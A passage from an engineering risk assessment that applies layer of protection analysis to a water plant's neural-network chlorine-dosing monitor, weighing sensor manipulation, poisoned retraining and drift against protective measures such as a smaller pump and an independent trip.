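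The best-known SWaT recording covers 11 days in December 2015, seven normal and four with attacks, and contains 946,722 samples. The researchers altered sensor values before they reached the controllers. In one attack, they made a tank look full, so a pump kept running while the real level fell below its lower limit. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, but iTrust now counts 41, so anyone publishing a detection rate should state which list they used. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes SWaT as one of the most widely used benchmarks in this field.

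The plant's engineers can use the recording to develop the network, but it cannot provide the numbers the assessment needs most. If the network caught 33 of the 41 attacks, its true detection rate for such attacks could be from about 66% to 90%. The researchers were also not trying to fool a particular neural network, so an intruder who does try would probably succeed more often.

False alarms are even harder to estimate. The three longest attack-free runs, from 2015, 2017 and 2023, last 409 hours in total. If the network raised no false alarm in any of them, the engineers could say with 95% confidence only that it would raise fewer than 64 a year. They can still look for drift by training the network on the 2015 run and testing it on the other two.

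They should leave out the start of the 2015 run. The researchers began with empty tanks, which took five to six hours to fill. A network trained on those hours might treat a tank drained by an attacker as normal.

### Two attacks and a nuisance

Engineers in the process industries often estimate accident frequencies with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) gives the formula, which multiplies the frequency of the starting event by the probability that each protective layer fails:

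accident frequency = starting events per year × P(layer 1 fails) × … × P(layer n fails)

On path A, an intruder reaches the plant's data network 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, and tries to overdose the water. The intruder hides the manipulation from the neural network with probability 0.6, and the trip fails with probability 0.01. On path B, someone poisons the retraining data 0.02 times a year. The retrained network ignores the overdose with probability 0.5, and the trip again fails with probability 0.01. An accident on either path costs €20 million in medical care, compensation, replacement water and pipe cleaning.

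The third risk is drift, which makes the network stop the dosing needlessly four times a year. The plant cannot send undisinfected water to the town, so it must stop production too. Each shutdown costs €30,000.

| Risk | Calculation | Events per year | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden manipulation | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.01 | 0.0003 | €6,000 |
| B, poisoned retraining | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | €2,000 |
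| Drift | | 4 | €120,000 |

Judged by expected cost alone, the owner should work on drift and largely ignore the attacks.

The intrusion rate is a guess, but recent events make it plausible. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reports malicious activity at more than 30 Minnesota community water systems in one week of July 2026. If 1,000 systems were exposed to the campaign, it affected 3% of them. According to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, the FBI said the attackers targeted two series of Allen-Bradley controllers, the make that SWaT uses. TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'* describes a study in which the security company Securin found that 791 controllers of one of these models were still reachable over the internet on 17 November.

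No contamination followed in Minnesota, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept running by hand. These attacks provide no evidence about the guess of 0.6, because none of the reports describes an attempt to deceive a neural network. That guess matters less, though, because path A would still cost only €10,000 a year if every attempt to hide succeeded.

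### When the trip shares the network's sensor

Suppose a contractor saves money by removing the trip's own chlorine sensor and connecting the trip to AIT-203, which the neural network also uses. An intruder who falsifies that reading, or slowly shifts it to poison the retraining data, now feeds a false value to both. The engineers raise the trip's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.3, rather than to 1, because some intruders will alter the reading only after the trip has received the true value.

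| Risk | Trip with its own sensor | Trip on the shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| A, hidden manipulation | €6,000 | €180,000 |
| B, poisoned retraining | €2,000 | €60,000 |
| Drift | €120,000 | €120,000 |

Path A now costs more than drift, which reverses the ranking, and the two attacks together cost twice as much. The neural network is no worse than before, so testing it alone would not reveal the change. A yearly test of the trip might not either, because the trip still works whenever AIT-203 reads correctly. The assessors can find this common-cause failure only by tracing the cable.

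A separate sensor is not enough if the trip is a programmable controller with a data link to the rest of the plant. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) extends the method to cover attackers who take over the control system and then use its link to reach the safety system. In its chemical reactor example, the limit for the safety system is one failure in 113 demands if attacks are ignored, and one in 500 with the attack probabilities chosen for the design.

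One of those probabilities is 0.0426, the chance that an attacker gets from the control system to the safety system. If the water plant's trip had such a link, its failure probability on path A would be

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.0426) ≈ 0.052,

and accidents on that path would be about five times as frequent. The owner therefore chooses a relay with no data connection.

### Changing the intrusion rate tenfold

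Tantawy and colleagues admit that there are no agreed figures for the probability of attacks, and suggest a sensitivity analysis for engineers reluctant to commit to a single figure. The table varies the intrusion rate by a factor of ten in each direction and keeps everything else the same.

| Intrusions per year | Path A, separate sensor | Path A, shared sensor | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | €600 | €18,000 | €120,000 |
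| 0.05 | €6,000 | €180,000 | €120,000 |
| 0.5 | €60,000 | €1,800,000 | €120,000 |

With a separate sensor, drift remains the largest expected cost throughout. Path A would have a higher expected cost only if intruders arrived more than once a year.

The reversed ranking is less certain. With a shared sensor, path A costs more than drift only if intrusions happen more often than once every 30 years. At the lowest rate in the table, even the two attacks combined cost less than drift.

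But the owner can decide about the sensor even though the ranking is uncertain. Giving the trip its own chlorine sensor saves €232,000 a year at the middle rate and about €75,000 at the lowest. The sensor costs far less than that, so it is worth buying even at the lowest rate.

### A small expected loss can still break the limit

With a separate sensor, the two attacks together cause an expected 0.0004 accidents a year, or one every 2,500 years. The expected loss is only €8,000 a year, less than the cost of one false shutdown. But the owner has also set a limit of 0.0001 a year for accidents that could poison the town, and the plant's rate is four times that limit.

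HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* distinguishes criteria that weigh costs against benefits from those that guarantee everyone a certain level of protection. Expected loss belongs to the first kind and a limit to the second. A risk above the limit is unacceptable however large the benefits, because a saving on false shutdowns does not compensate the people who drink the water. Over 30 years, the chance of an accident at this plant is about 1.2%, and in a country with 1,000 such plants, one accident would be expected every two and a half years.

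The owner took the number 0.0001 from HSE, which uses it as the highest tolerable risk of death per year for a member of the public. Risktec lists the same value among criteria in general international use. However, the owner applies the limit to the chance of an accident, while HSE applies it to one person's risk of dying. If an accident gave the most exposed resident a 1% chance of dying, that person's risk would be 0.000004 a year, well within HSE's limit.

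The stricter use is reasonable for an accident that could hurt thousands of people at once. HSE says that its limits rarely decide a case, because public concern about such events often matters more. Tantawy and colleagues use an even stricter target, one in a million a year, for a reactor overflow that could kill two or more people. The owner should write down the reason for the limit before seeing the results, since it would be easy to pick a limit that the plant already meets.

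The plant also fails this limit if intrusions are ten times rarer, with 0.00013 accidents a year. Most of that total, 0.0001, comes from path B. If poisoning were also ten times rarer, the total would fall to 0.00004 and the plant would pass. The result therefore depends on two guesses, the rates of intrusion and poisoning. The owner can either justify both or add enough protection to make them matter less.

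### Choosing the measures

Before choosing, the owner should also count accidents that nobody causes on purpose, such as the one in Massachusetts. Tantawy and colleagues assume that a control system fails 0.1 times a year. If every such failure caused an overdose and the neural network missed 5% of them, the plant would have another 50 accidents per million years, for a total of 450 against a limit of 100.

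To avoid false shutdowns, the neural network could instead warn the operator, who would test a water sample by hand and decide whether to stop production. This would cut the cost of false alarms from €120,000 to about €14,000 a year, if each test costs €500 and the operator wrongly stops production one time in ten. Operators typically mishandle about one alarm in ten, so some real overdoses would also continue. The plant would need a storage tank large enough to hold the water during the test.

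This change hardly affects the attacks, because the network already misses most of them. But it nearly triples the accidents from ordinary faults, which the network is good at catching. The owner can accept the change only with stronger physical protection.

A smaller dosing pump provides some. The highest dose it can deliver is

dose = pump rate × strength of the solution / water flow.

The plant treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour and uses a solution with 100 grams of chlorine per litre. A normal dose of 2 milligrams per litre takes 10 litres of solution an hour. The current pump can deliver 200 litres an hour, enough for 40 milligrams per litre. A pump with a maximum of 20 litres an hour could at most double the normal dose, even if an intruder entered a higher setting in the control system. The new setting at Oldsmar was 111 times the old one. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory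 (TLP:WHITE)* reports that US agencies recommended this kind of physical protection after Oldsmar, particularly for small utilities with little cybersecurity expertise.

The smaller pump could still reach 40 milligrams per litre if the water flow fell to a tenth, so the engineers add a mechanical switch that stops the pump at low flow. They assume the smaller pump and switch together fail once in ten overdoses.

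The table gives the total accident frequency if the owner adopts only one measure, and an invented yearly cost for each.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Accidents per million years | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 450 | |
| Network warns and operator decides | Operator fails one time in ten | 575 | Saves €106,000 |
| Test the trip every three months instead of every year | Trip fails with probability 0.0025 | 113 | €4,000 |
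| Smaller pump and flow switch | Stops nine overdoses in ten | 45 | €6,000 |
| Close remote access and send data outwards only | 0.01 intrusions a year | 210 | €15,000 |
| Test every retrained network on fixed recordings of attacks | Poisoning succeeds with probability 0.1 | 370 | €10,000 |

The smaller pump is the only measure that meets the limit on its own. With the pump installed, closing remote access prevents only about €480 a year in expected overdose losses. The owner still closes it because doing so also prevents outages like those in Minnesota, and because CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of a plant without giving outside systems lasting access to the plant. Fixed tests for retrained networks are also worth keeping because they detect accidental errors as well as data poisoning.

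The owner rejects a second neural network, which would cost €50,000 a year. After the other measures, the expected cost of all remaining attacks is about €51 a year, so the second network would cost nearly 1,000 times what it could save. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, companies should spend more on safety than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify, but the highest ratio of cost to benefit it mentions is 10. For risks above the tolerable limit, the guidance requires action almost regardless of cost.

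### Recalculating and recording what remains

The owner adopts all five measures in the table, and the assessors recalculate the accident frequencies, which are given per million years. The last column assumes that intrusions are ten times as frequent as first estimated and that closing remote access has no effect.

| Cause | Before | After | After, with 0.5 intrusions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden manipulation | 300 | 1.6 | 80 |
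| B, poisoned retraining | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary faults | 50 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | 450 | 6.2 | 85 |

The plant now meets its limit of 100 even in the last column. The five measures together also save about €71,000 a year, because the owner no longer pays for most of the false shutdowns.

Readers should not take the figure of 6.2 accidents per million years literally, because it depends on the trip and the smaller pump failing independently, and one careless mechanic could disable both. It is more useful to know how often the plant relies on these two physical protections. An overdose is expected to get past the neural network and the operator about once in 40 years. The plant meets its limit if both protections fail in fewer than one in 250 of those cases. The calculation uses one in 4,000, which leaves a wide margin for shared causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

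The owner signs a record of the remaining risk, the assumptions behind it, the person responsible for each measure and what the calculation leaves out. An intruder could lower the chlorine instead of raising it and let germs through, and neither the trip nor the smaller pump would prevent this. The plant needs a separate attack tree for that danger and a separate alarm for low chlorine. It also needs a way to restart by hand if an intruder sets off the trip on purpose. CBS News reports that when the attack on the Minnesota town of Braham stopped its well, workers restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. The town's water tower normally holds enough for two days.

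HSE expects companies to review tolerable risks periodically. The owner schedules a review every year and will repeat the assessment earlier if any of these things happens:

- Someone connects the trip to AIT-203 or to the data network. With a shared sensor, even the improved plant would have about 740 accidents per million years.
- The trip fails a test, or stops an overdose that the neural network missed.
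- The network raises five or more false warnings in three months. If the rate were still four a year, the chance of that would be about 0.4%, so drift has probably become worse.
- An intruder reaches the data network. At the new estimate of 0.01 a year, an intrusion in the first year would have a chance of only 1%, which would cast doubt on the estimate.
- The plant buys a stronger chlorine solution or a larger pump, or treats much less water, because each of these raises the highest possible dose.
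- Attackers start to target the same make of controller, as they did in July 2026.
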